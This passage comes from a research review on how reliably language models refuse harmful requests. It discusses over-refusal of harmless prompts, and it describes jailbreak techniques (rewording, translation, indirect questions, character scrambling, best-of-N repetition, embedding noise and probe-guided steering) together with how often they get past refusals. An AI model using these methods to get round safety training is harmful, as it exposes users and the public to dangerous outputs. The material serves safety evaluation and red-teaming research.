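If escapes were spread evenly across prompts, about 49 of the 66 prompts would have had one, but only 21 did. For GPT-4o, an even rate of 4.37 percent would have produced an escape in 67 percent of prompts, or about 44 of 65, but only 18 had one. In both models, the prompts with any escapes averaged about four each.

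The clustering can also be expressed as a correlation between rewordings of the same prompt. Suppose each prompt has its own escape probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For either model, the curve that matches both the average escape rate and the share of prompts with no escape implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two rewordings of the same prompt. With 25 rewordings per prompt, this correlation makes the 1,649 runs about as informative on the average escape rate as 240 independent ones. The standard error of GPT-4.1's escape rate is then about 1.5 percentage points. The two models' rates differ by only 0.9 points, less than this standard error, though Heverin reads the results as showing tighter enforcement in GPT-4o.

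Heverin also states that a few fragile prompts do not drive the differences between types of output. He supports this with generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for the similarity of runs from the same prompt. The method makes the error estimates more reliable, but it can't show that fragility is widespread, and the counts above show that it isn't.

### What caused the escapes

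Some of the escapes may have been correct answers to milder requests, such as requests for a high-level or non-operational description. Excluding these rewordings would show how much they affect the total, but Heverin does not report escape rates for each family of rewordings. The coding adds more uncertainty, because the partial compliance category includes refusals with explanations or context, and the study has one author and reports no second coder.

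Some of Heverin's fragile prompts may have been unstable even without rewording. Heverin ran each rewording once and did not rerun the original prompts. A prompt that is refused 95 percent of the time would usually pass the initial check, but repeating it 25 times with the same wording would produce at least one non-refusal 72 percent of the time. In Larsen's repeated runs, 14.3 percent of prompts fell below the stability threshold without any rewording.

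The clustering holds despite both objections. Every prompt went through the same families of rewording, including the milder ones, yet about 70 percent of the prompts never produced an escape, so whatever made the models answer affected some requests far more than others.

### Rewording with a check for noise

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. The researchers took 370 harmful requests from public test sets and sent each to five models in five forms: the original, a machine-made paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same texts and ran at temperature zero. A Claude model judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request, and its labels agreed closely with those of a human annotator.

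Rewording requests barely changed the average rate of unsafe behaviour. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, 6 were statistically significant, and 5 of those showed less unsafe behaviour after rewording. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 7.6 to 13.5 percent with Chinese translations. But different requests led to unsafe behaviour in different forms, so the share that did so in at least one form was higher than the share for any single form.

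| Model | Unsafe as first worded | Unsafe in any of five forms | Expected if forms failed independently | Harmless prompts refused only when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 58% | 18% |

The fourth column repeats the clustering test and is calculated from each form's failure rate. Failures were again concentrated in a minority of requests, though less so for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the other models. A benchmark that used only the original wording would have found about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures and about three-quarters of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek-V3's.

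To check for noise, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of 370 requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording, but neither model went from safe to unsafe on any request. For these two models, rewording caused the new failures. The same check might give a different result for other models. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a request to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement, which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 identical runs. The model's behaviour varied even at temperature zero.

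According to the judge, 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the harmful intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect questions did. Excluding the requests whose intent had changed reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 27.8 to 25.9 percent, so changed meaning explains little of the effect. However, the rewordings are not very diverse, because three of the four kinds came from the same Chinese translation software. They were also not designed to get past a refusal. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) rewrote harmful prompts in other styles, and the new versions were consistently riskier than the originals.

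### The boundary from the harmless side

The last column of the table comes from the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Depending on the model, 6 to 18 percent of these prompts got an answer in their original wording but a refusal in at least one other wording, which a single test of the original would miss. These refusals help locate the boundary of the refusal basin, because it runs between a harmless prompt that a model refuses and a close paraphrase that it answers. The two halves of the experiment use requests on different topics, so the similar rates do not prove that the same cause explains both.

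Anonto and colleagues mapped this side with a larger set called ParaGuard, the roughly 10,000 harmless prompts in the confusion study described earlier. The starting prompts came from three collections of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and the variants changed words, changed the formality, or softened or hardened keywords. Each variant had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to its original and share at most 90 percent of its characters with the original. It also had to receive a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70 from automatic classifiers, which excludes prompts that look entirely safe.

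The confusion score compares a refused prompt $r$ with each of its five nearest answered prompts. For an answered prompt $a$, it is

$$C(a, r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,L.$$

Here $D$ is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of matched tokens, and $P$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. $L$ is the difference in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to the model), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A prompt's confusion index is the average of $C$ over its five neighbours. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refusals with an index of at least 0.75, and its confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

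Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9 and 0.4 percent, or 204 refusals and 2. The cutoff, which is above both models' averages, exaggerates this contrast. The score itself also has a problem. All three of its terms are differences, so it rises as the refused and answered prompts become less alike to the model, but a contradiction would seem worst when they are nearly identical. A high score may mean that the model separated equivalent requests arbitrarily, or that it detected a difference that the sentence encoder missed.

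The search for neighbours makes this worse because it always returns five answered prompts, however distant, and does not require them to be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Llama 2 13B refused 62 percent of ParaGuard prompts, which left far fewer answered prompts to search. It also had the highest confusion rate, 50 percent, which may partly reflect more distant neighbours.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals of riskier-looking wording were more consistent, but the data do not show that risk made any difference. Among refused paraphrases that looked risky, 28 percent were highly confused, compared with about 60 percent in groups of safer-looking ones. However, the risky paraphrases also shared few characters with their originals, while most of the safer ones shared many. In two groups with equally low overlap, the figures were 27.8 percent for risky wording and 27.3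 percent for safe wording. These percentages represent only 5 of about 18 refusals and 3 of about 11.

The refusal labels and the definition of a paraphrase are both loose. Negating one word can leave two sentences with a similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.60 could easily admit prompts that ask for different things. Responses counted as refusals if they matched keyword rules, but harmless answers often contain words such as "can't". If 2 percent of all answers matched by chance, more than two-fifths of Mistral's apparent refusals would be answers. Missed refusals are a smaller concern with older models, which tend to refuse in the same words. In Li and colleagues' data, 72 percent of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical. A simpler use of ParaGuard would be to have people check the paraphrases, then count the starting prompts for which a model refuses some versions and answers others.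 That would measure inconsistency without a confusion score.

### Which words matter

Changing one word at a time makes it easier to keep a prompt's meaning fixed. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested single-word changes on eight open models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family and Gemma 4. The researchers took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that a separate judge accepted as equivalent. Each model answered every version ten times. The synonyms lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that the researchers expected not to matter changed the rate by at most 2 points.

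This is good evidence that wording alone can move a harmless prompt towards or across the boundary. It does not show how much a typical synonym matters, because Zhang and colleagues used one model's internal activations to choose words likely to have an effect. The effect of adding a word is harder to interpret. When they appended sexual or violent terms to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, refusal rose by 37 points more than it did with neutral words. But in nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word may have changed what was being asked.

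A deliberate search can find harmless prompts that lie deeper in the region models refuse. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite prompts repeatedly, adding alarming words, contexts or emotions. The search discarded versions that GPT-4o judged unsafe and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B was likely to refuse. Llama refused 65 percent of the resulting 582 prompts, compared with 13 percent of those in XSTest. Claude 3.5, which had no part in the search, refused 74 percent of the new prompts and 19 percent of those in XSTest. Human annotators judged about 93 percent of the new prompts safe and most of the rest debatable.

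One prompt from the search asked for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". Llama refused it, but answered when Wu and colleagues changed "dangerous" to "bold" and "explode" to "burst". The refusal basin therefore includes some plainly harmless requests, but these results don't show how common such refusals are, because the search kept only prompts with high refusal.

Wording seems to matter less when a request is clearly harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a Qwen model refused 59 percent of harmless requests with alarming wording and 8 percent of those without it, but refused every harmful request either way. A refusal rate that high could hide an effect of wording. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, where $R$ is the probability of refusal, going from 8 to 59 percent is an increase of 2.8. A decrease of the same size would only lower a refusal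 probability of 0.999 to 0.98, which a small test could miss. In a second comparison, with lower refusal rates, removing alarming words reduced refusal of harmful requests from 66 to 59 percent. Harmless requests with alarming wording were refused only 12 percent of the time, so harmfulness affected refusal much more than wording did.

Grammar may also affect refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that commands and statements produced the most refusals for harmful requests, at 100 and 98 percent, and for harmless ones, at 25 and 30 percent. If rewording shifts the log-odds of refusal modestly for most prompts, it will change the outcome mainly for those already near the boundary. That would explain why the same rewordings leave the outcome unchanged for most prompts and repeatedly flip it for a few, and it implies that the shift needed to flip a refusal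 differs greatly between prompts.

### Evidence from newer models

Few studies have tested the consistency of models released in 2026. Zhang and colleagues test several, all small enough to run locally. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports another test, which put a statement that the user was a lawyer before 200 requests, in two wordings. A Llama model refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other. Apertus, another model, refused 34 and 57. Llama's nearly equal totals do not establish consistency, because the model could have refused different requests each time.

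Developers report refusal rates for far more capable models in the system cards they publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the user's message), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's own website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53 percent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 percent of benign ones. Some of the failures resembled Heverin's partial compliance, in that the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative and notes that many of these answers discouraged drug use.

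OpenAI scores GPT-5.5 by category of disallowed content. For GPT-5.6, it reports results on conversations representing difficult examples from real use, because its older tests had become too easy. Rates like these are averages over different requests, so they do not show whether a model treats two wordings of the same request alike.

How much rewording helps a user depends on how the model's failures are spread across requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gives harmful answers to 5.33 percent of harmful requests. If every wording of every request had that same chance of failing, a user who tried five wordings of each would get at least one harmful answer for 24 percent of requests. If the failures all came from a fixed group of requests that failed in any wording, the figure would stay at 5.33 percent.

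## How high the barriers around a refusal are

An experimenter can measure how widely failure rates differ between requests by making a small random change to each request, sampling an answer, and repeating this hundreds or thousands of times with a new change each time. The share of unsafe answers to a request estimates its escape chance $q$, the probability that one random change leads to an unsafe answer. A harmless reply to a harmful request counts as safe, even if it isn't a refusal.

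If the tries are independent, a request gets through $N$ of them without an unsafe answer with probability $(1-q)^N$. The share of a whole set of requests that does so is

$$F(N) = \big\langle (1-q)^N \big\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean an average over requests. With one try, $F$ depends only on the average of $q$. With more tries, requests with a high escape chance drop out, and $F$ depends more and more on those with the lowest. The shape of the curve therefore contains information about the best-protected requests, which a single test cannot provide.

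### A power law in the number of tries

A quantity follows a power law if multiplying the number of tries by some factor always shrinks the quantity by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many tries leaves a tenth as many requests unbroken. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported a law of this kind for attacks on several well-known models, including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini:

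$$-\ln\big(1 - F(N)\big) \approx C N^{-b}.$$

When few requests remain unbroken, the left side is nearly equal to $F(N)$ itself.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is puzzling, because $(1-q)^N$ falls exponentially for any one request, much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential fall for individual requests in the 2024 data, then showed how the average of such curves can still follow a power law. If $q$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average of $(1-q)^N$ is exactly $1/(N+1)$, a power law with exponent 1. In general, an exponent of $b$ requires the density of requests near $q = 0$ to be proportional to $q^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B departed from the law because it had no such group of very resistant requests, with $q$ near 0. Every request eventually got an unsafe answer,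 and the attack's failures disappeared faster than under any power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea for prediction. They assumed that $q$ follows a beta distribution across requests, which gives $F(N) \approx C N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$, where the parameter $\alpha$ controls how many requests have a $q$ near zero. They tested 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true $q$, had an error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

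The ranking of attacks by success rate also depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters succeeded less often on the first try than text written by a trained attack model, but more often by the fifteenth.

The beta distribution passed statistical checks in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had a $q$ near 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues also describe an extension in which some requests cannot be broken, so the success rate levels off below 100 percent. A finite experiment cannot distinguish such requests from ones with a tiny $q$.

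Fitting a straight line to the logarithms, the usual way to estimate a power law, also has problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points on the curve all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and that some are much more precise than others. A power law may also hold only for large $N$, in which case a line fitted to the first hundred tries can have the wrong slope. Their method, like that of Feng and colleagues, fits a beta distribution to the counts of successes. Both methods require every try to be independent and have the same chance of success, so neither applies to a user who learns from earlier refusals.

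A second 2026 account allows for an exponential stage. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive

$$F(N) \approx C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}.$$

If some requests have a $q$ arbitrarily close to zero, then $\mu = 0$ and the power law remains. If every request has a $q$ above some positive minimum, then $\mu$ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues found a power law when they sampled answers to the plain requests, and an exponential correction when they added text optimised to defeat the model's safety training. The correction was large for a small Llama model, but a stronger GPT model still followed the power law with the added text.

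### Two barriers

These accounts describe how escape chances vary across requests but not where they come from. In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli proposes a mechanism borrowed from chemistry, where the chance of crossing an energy barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. For one perturbed version of a request, the chance that a sampled answer is unsafe is

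$$p = e^{-a - h/T},$$

with a cap at 1. Here $T$ is the sampling temperature.

The fixed barrier $a$ depends on the request but not on the perturbation, and it limits the chance of an unsafe answer to at most $e^{-a}$. The perturbation-dependent barrier $h$ is at least zero and takes a new random value with each perturbation. If $a = 2$ and the temperature $T$ is 1, a perturbation with $h = 0$ gives an unsafe answer 13.5 percent of the time, and one with $h = 3$ does so only 0.7 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 does not change the first figure but reduces the second to 0.03 percent.

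Biroli assumes that $h$ follows an exponential distribution, in which higher values are steadily rarer. The average $h$ for a given request is $1/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ means that most perturbations meet a high barrier. Each request has its own $a$ and $\beta$, and across requests $a$ and $\ln \beta$ each follow a bell curve. The five parameters are the means and spreads of these two curves and the correlation between $a$ and $\ln \beta$.

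Averaging $p$ over all perturbations of a request gives its escape chance $q$. The effective barrier is minus the logarithm of that chance, and under the exponential assumption it has a simple form:

$$E = -\ln q = a + \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta T}\right).$$

A high perturbation-dependent barrier $h$ adds less to $E$ than its average height, because most unsafe answers come from the few perturbations with a low $h$. At temperature 1, an average $h$ of 8 adds only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

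Biroli sampled many answers to each perturbed prompt, because one answer per perturbation would give $E$ but not how it divides between the two barriers. If the unsafe rate is about the same for every perturbation, the fixed barrier provides most of the protection. If the rate varies widely, the perturbation-dependent barrier matters more.

### Before and after instruction training

Biroli fitted the five parameters to five open models, using requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The perturbation was random noise added to the input embeddings of the user's words, and the classifier Granite Guardian labelled the answers. The table gives the average $h$ for a request with the mean value of $\ln \beta$, and the typical unsafe rate, calculated as $e^{-E}$ at the mean effective barrier.

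| Model | Mean fixed barrier | Average perturbation-dependent barrier | Mean effective barrier | Spread of effective barrier | Typical unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.14 | 8.1 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.81 | 2.5 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 7.2 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
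| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.40 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |

The first two rows show the same model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Training raised the mean effective barrier from 0.72 to 4.40, which cut the typical unsafe rate from $e^{-0.72} \approx 49$ percent to $e^{-4.40} \approx 1.2$ percent. The fixed barrier accounted for less than half of the rise in the mean effective barrier.

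A rate of 1.2 percent offers limited protection against repetition. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0123)^{100} \approx 71\%.$$

This figure is for a request with an average barrier, but barriers vary widely between requests, with a spread of 1.76. The chance over 100 tries is 99.9 percent for a request one standard deviation below the mean, 19 percent at one standard deviation above, and about 4 percent at two above.

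The spread also makes the average rate misleading. Under the fitted curve, the average escape chance across requests is about 5 percent, four times the typical one, because a few weakly protected requests raise it. If every request had a 5 percent chance, more than 99 percent of them would get an unsafe answer within 100 tries. With the fitted spread, about 63 percent would. The same clustering appeared when Heverin reworded prompts.

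### How well the barrier model predicts

The main data came from the two Qwen instruct models. For each of 400 requests, Biroli drew 100 perturbations and sampled 300 answers to each, then ran a separate test of 10,000 new perturbations with one answer each. The other three models were tested on only 100 requests, with 40 perturbations per request and 20 or 32 answers per perturbation.

The five-parameter model reproduced the attack success rates in the main data from the 3B model with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two parameters to each request separately, 800 in all, gave an error of 3.4 points. The similar errors support using the bell curves to summarize how requests differ.

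A harder test was to predict the share of requests still unbroken between 100 and 10,000 perturbations. The barrier model's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models, while the beta distribution of Feng and colleagues was off by 1.7 for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 7B model. When Biroli repeated the test with stricter labels, the barrier model again did better than the beta distribution and a fitted power law. The barrier model also had the lowest error on a second set of 200 requests under the Granite labels. With stricter labels on that set, most or many requests never produced an unsafe answer, and all the curves fitted well.

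These errors are consistent with the good results that Feng and colleagues report. If 1 percent of requests remain unbroken and a forecast gives 2 percent, the forecast is off by only one percentage point, but it is twice the true value. For the smaller Qwen model, the beta and barrier curves were equally accurate up to about 300 perturbations.

The long-range forecasts use a lot of data, which limits their practical value. The fit used 100 perturbations with 300 answers each, or 30,000 answers per request, to predict a run of 10,000 perturbations. It extrapolates to more perturbations, but the experiment it starts from is already large.

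A temperature test on the 3B model supports the separation into two barriers more directly. If temperature affects only $h$, one can calculate the unsafe rate at a new temperature from the rate at temperature 1. For $a = 1.8$ and an unsafe rate of 5 percent at temperature 1, the predicted rate at temperature 0.5 is 1.5 percent. If temperature affected the whole barrier, the predicted rate would be $0.05^2$, or 0.25 percent. Across four new temperatures, predictions that assumed temperature affects only $h$ had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than predictions that assumed it affects the whole barrier.

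The formula also implies that unsafe answers become more common at higher temperatures. In a smaller experiment on 30 of the requests, Biroli measured unsafe answer rates of 3.1, 5.6 and 9.8 percent at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. But Larsen, who used unperturbed prompts, found that full compliance was least common at the highest temperature tested, 1.0. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become too incoherent to help. The formula may therefore not apply to ordinary prompts or to a judge that requires a useful answer.

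### Reading the barrier before the answer

If $h$ depends on the perturbation, it might be predictable from the model's internal activations before the answer begins. To test this, Biroli trained a linear probe, a fitted weighted sum of activations, on the last token of each perturbed prompt. The probe predicted how that perturbation's unsafe rate would compare with the rates of other perturbations of the same request. On requests left out of the fitting, it explained 69 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.69$).

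That figure comes from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 1,000 answers to each perturbation of 60 requests. On the smaller or less heavily sampled data for all five models, results ranged from 0.19 for Gemma to 0.76 for Llama. Random sampling explains part of the gap. With so few answers per perturbation, even a perfect probe could have reached only about 0.44 for Gemma, compared with 0.94 for Llama.

This correlation could arise even if the probe had found nothing that affects the answer. Biroli therefore changed the noise by less than 2 percent of its length, in the direction the probe associated with a lower barrier. The unsafe rate rose from 5.6 to 16.4 percent. A step in the opposite direction reduced it to 2.2 percent, and steps in random directions had almost no effect. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore contain much of what determines the unsafe rate. But many mechanisms would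 have this property, so the result is not specific evidence for the exponential distribution or the chemical analogy.

### Why Gemma and Llama differ

Gemma and Llama have similar mean effective barriers, 3.03 and 2.75, but nearly opposite components. At temperature 1, a request with Gemma's average fixed barrier and average $\ln \beta$ has an unsafe rate of at most 7 percent, and half of all perturbations give a rate above 5 percent. The rate is low under every perturbation and depends little on which one the request receives.

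For Llama, the ceiling is 63 percent. More than half of perturbations give an unsafe rate below 1 percent, but almost a quarter give one above 10 percent. Llama's protection depends on most perturbations meeting a high barrier, and it largely disappears for those that do not. A single average would hide how this differs from Gemma, whose barriers are fairly even and slightly below full height, while Llama's are mostly higher but very low in places.

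The weak probe result for Gemma fits this account, because its perturbations vary little and so give a probe little to predict. But the comparison rests on 100 requests per model and 32 answers per perturbation. Llama's estimates also depend on how one treats the requests that never produced an unsafe answer. Biroli treated these as having a barrier of at least a certain height. An earlier method dropped requests with too few unsafe answers, which put Llama's mean effective barrier at 2.05 instead of 2.75.

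### The dispute over the power law

The barrier model implies that the exponent keeps rising as $N$ grows, because its bell curve for $E$ makes requests with extremely low escape chances rarer than a power law requires. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 perturbations to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A stricter judge gave lower values with the same steady rise. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for that model over that range, but the exponent could still be constant for other models and attacks, or at larger numbers of tries.

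The exponential stage may come from the finite size of the test set. $F(N)$ is an average of one exponential curve per request, and in a finite set only the most resistant request contributes after enough tries. The average must then fall exponentially, whatever the distribution in a larger population. Biroli found that random subsets of the 400 requests behaved this way, and that the exponential stage began later in larger subsets.

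This could also explain Halder and colleagues' results with added adversarial text, because an attack that raises every request's escape chance would bring a finite set to its exponential stage sooner. But Biroli did not test that kind of attack, and a real minimum escape chance would produce the same curve. Repeating the experiment with more requests would help separate the explanations, because the exponential stage should move to larger $N$ only if it is a finite-size effect.

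Errors by the judge can create a false minimum. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, there is a 63 percent chance that it flags at least one of 100. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request and measured a success rate of 100 percent with keyword matching but 50 percent with a model as judge. In Biroli's data for the smaller Qwen model, false alarms made up nearly all the unsafe labels on the 20 most resistant requests, so the exponential stage there mostly reflects the judge's errors.

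Most of this dispute concerns the requests that are hardest to break, but a developer may care more about the easiest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote many queries seeking the same dangerous information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest escape chance among 10,000 to 90,000. Extrapolating from the ten most successful queries in each sample gave forecasts that were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of $-\ln q$ for all the sampled queries gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time. That curve differs from Biroli's, in which $-\ln q$ itself is normal, but the result suggests that a distribution that describes typical and resistant requests well may fail for the most vulnerable ones.

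### Noise, models and judges

The effective barriers in the table are a poor ranking of model safety, because Biroli chose the noise strength separately for each of the four instruction-trained models, aiming for a median unsafe rate between 1 and 5 percent. That range corresponds to an effective barrier between 4.6 and 3.0, so the similar values for Gemma, Llama and the smaller Qwen model are mostly a result of how the noise was chosen. Some adjustment was necessary because the scale of the embeddings differs about tenfold between families, but with different noise for each model, the experiment cannot show which one withstands more.

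The "fixed" barrier depends on the strength of the noise. When Biroli doubled the noise for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.024 to 0.048, the mean fixed barrier fell from 5.00 to 1.66. The contrast between Gemma and Llama might also change at other noise levels. Llama's usable noise range was especially narrow, with a median unsafe rate of 0 at a noise level of 0.013 and 18 percent at 0.017. The comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training is more reliable because both versions received the same noise.

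The effective barrier also depends on the kind of perturbation. Scrambling letters and changing capitals gave the 3B model a barrier of 4.27, compared with 3.01 for the usual embedding noise on the same 100 requests. The five-parameter form still fitted well, but Biroli did not test paraphrases or other edits that could change the meaning. All five models are small open ones from 2024, and it is unknown whether the same form describes the much more capable models of 2026.

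The choice of judge may be the largest source of uncertainty. On identical answers from the 3B model, Granite flagged 4.4 percent as unsafe, while a stricter classifier from the HarmBench test suite flagged 0.3 percent. The mean effective barrier was 3.07 with Granite's labels and 6.53 with the HarmBench classifier's. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching to the stricter judge raised the mean barrier from 4.40 to 6.07, which lowers the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 tries from 71 percent to 21 percent.

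Biroli also labelled 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14 percent of the answers Granite had flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent for the HarmBench classifier. Correcting for these false alarms alone could make the barriers look much higher than the Granite figures, but the judges also missed harmful answers. Of 96 clearly labelled answers that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. At that proportion, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful answers among the 3.8 million they passed in that run, four times as many as they caught together. The overall harmful rate would then be 3.7 percent, close to Granite's 4.4 percent even though Granite flagged mostly the wrong answers. Three cases are far too few to establish this, and the 95 percent interval for the share of harmful answers among those passed runs from 1 to 9 percent.

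## Maps of the regions where refusal fails

A reworded request that gets a harmful answer may be an isolated exception or part of a large, connected region where the model fails. Training the model on that one prompt might fix an isolated exception, but in a connected region, a user who finds one working prompt can reach many others through small edits.

### Isolated points or connected regions

Researchers have long asked the same question about image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to such mislabelled images. The noise had to be much stronger than the change that caused the error to restore the correct label every time, so the errors were not isolated points. The areas around correctly labelled images were even more stable.

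Later work looked at whole regions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) gave evidence that a continuous path connects any two images with the same label, and that every image along the path has that label too. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in these regions. They drew closed loops through images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with more such images. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops on six classifiers, at the resolution they tested. They point out that a region can be in one piece even if tiny changes to its images move them out of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report that in models that read both images and text, continuous paths also connect images that cause harmful answers.

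Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, and chains of single edits may easily link prompts. Suppose each prompt has 1,000 neighbours, each one edit away, and a random 1 percent of all prompts get harmful answers. Each failing prompt then has about ten failing neighbours, each of those has about ten more, and nearly all failing prompts belong to one huge region, even though 99 percent of prompts are safe. The density of failures in an area is therefore more informative than whether they connect.

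Different kinds of failure may also occupy different regions. *TERM* (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for several families of adversarial prompts and found them spread over multiple regions, some of which overlapped with those of harmless prompts. The paper treats these plots only as qualitative evidence.

### A search for the worst answer in every cell

Munshi and colleagues mapped failures with a quality-diversity search, which looks for many different failures instead of the single worst one. They scored indirectness and claimed authority from 0 to 1 and divided the map of these two scores into a 25 by 25 grid.

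The search started with 100 prompts. At each step, it altered a stored prompt, sent the new version to the model, and scored both the prompt and the answer. It stored the new prompt if that prompt fell in an empty cell or produced a more harmful answer than the one already recorded there. Each model received 15,000 queries.

The landscape's height is a harm score from 0 to 1, not a refusal probability. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each answer on ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating became the answer's score. A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5.

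| Model | Explored cells, of 625 | Failing cells | Failing share of explored cells | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama's map is a high plateau crossed by a few narrow channels. GPT-OSS-20B has scattered patches of failure, where a small change in coordinates can turn a harmful answer into a safe one. GPT-5-Mini's map is almost flat. Munshi and colleagues interpret these maps as signs that Llama's safety training is shallow, that a developer could patch the holes in GPT-OSS-20B, and that GPT-5-Mini has a qualitatively stronger mechanism. In shorter runs of 3,000 queries, Mistral Large 3 failed in about 84 percent of explored cells and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59 percent.

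### How scattered failures can fill a map

Each cell shows only the worst answer found there, which can make rare failures look continuous. Llama's 15,000 queries amount to about 38 per explored cell. If every prompt had the same 7 percent chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 38 tries would be about 94 percent, which matches the measured share of failing cells. GPT-OSS-20B had about 66 queries per explored cell, so a uniform failure rate of 1.5 percent would make about 63 percent of its cells fail, scattered at random. Different failure rates alone could therefore produce both the plateau and the patches, even if failures did not depend on a prompt's position. However, the real queries were not spread evenly, and GPT-OSS-20B's failures were concentrated in one corner and along one edge. That may be real structure, or the search may have spent more queries there.

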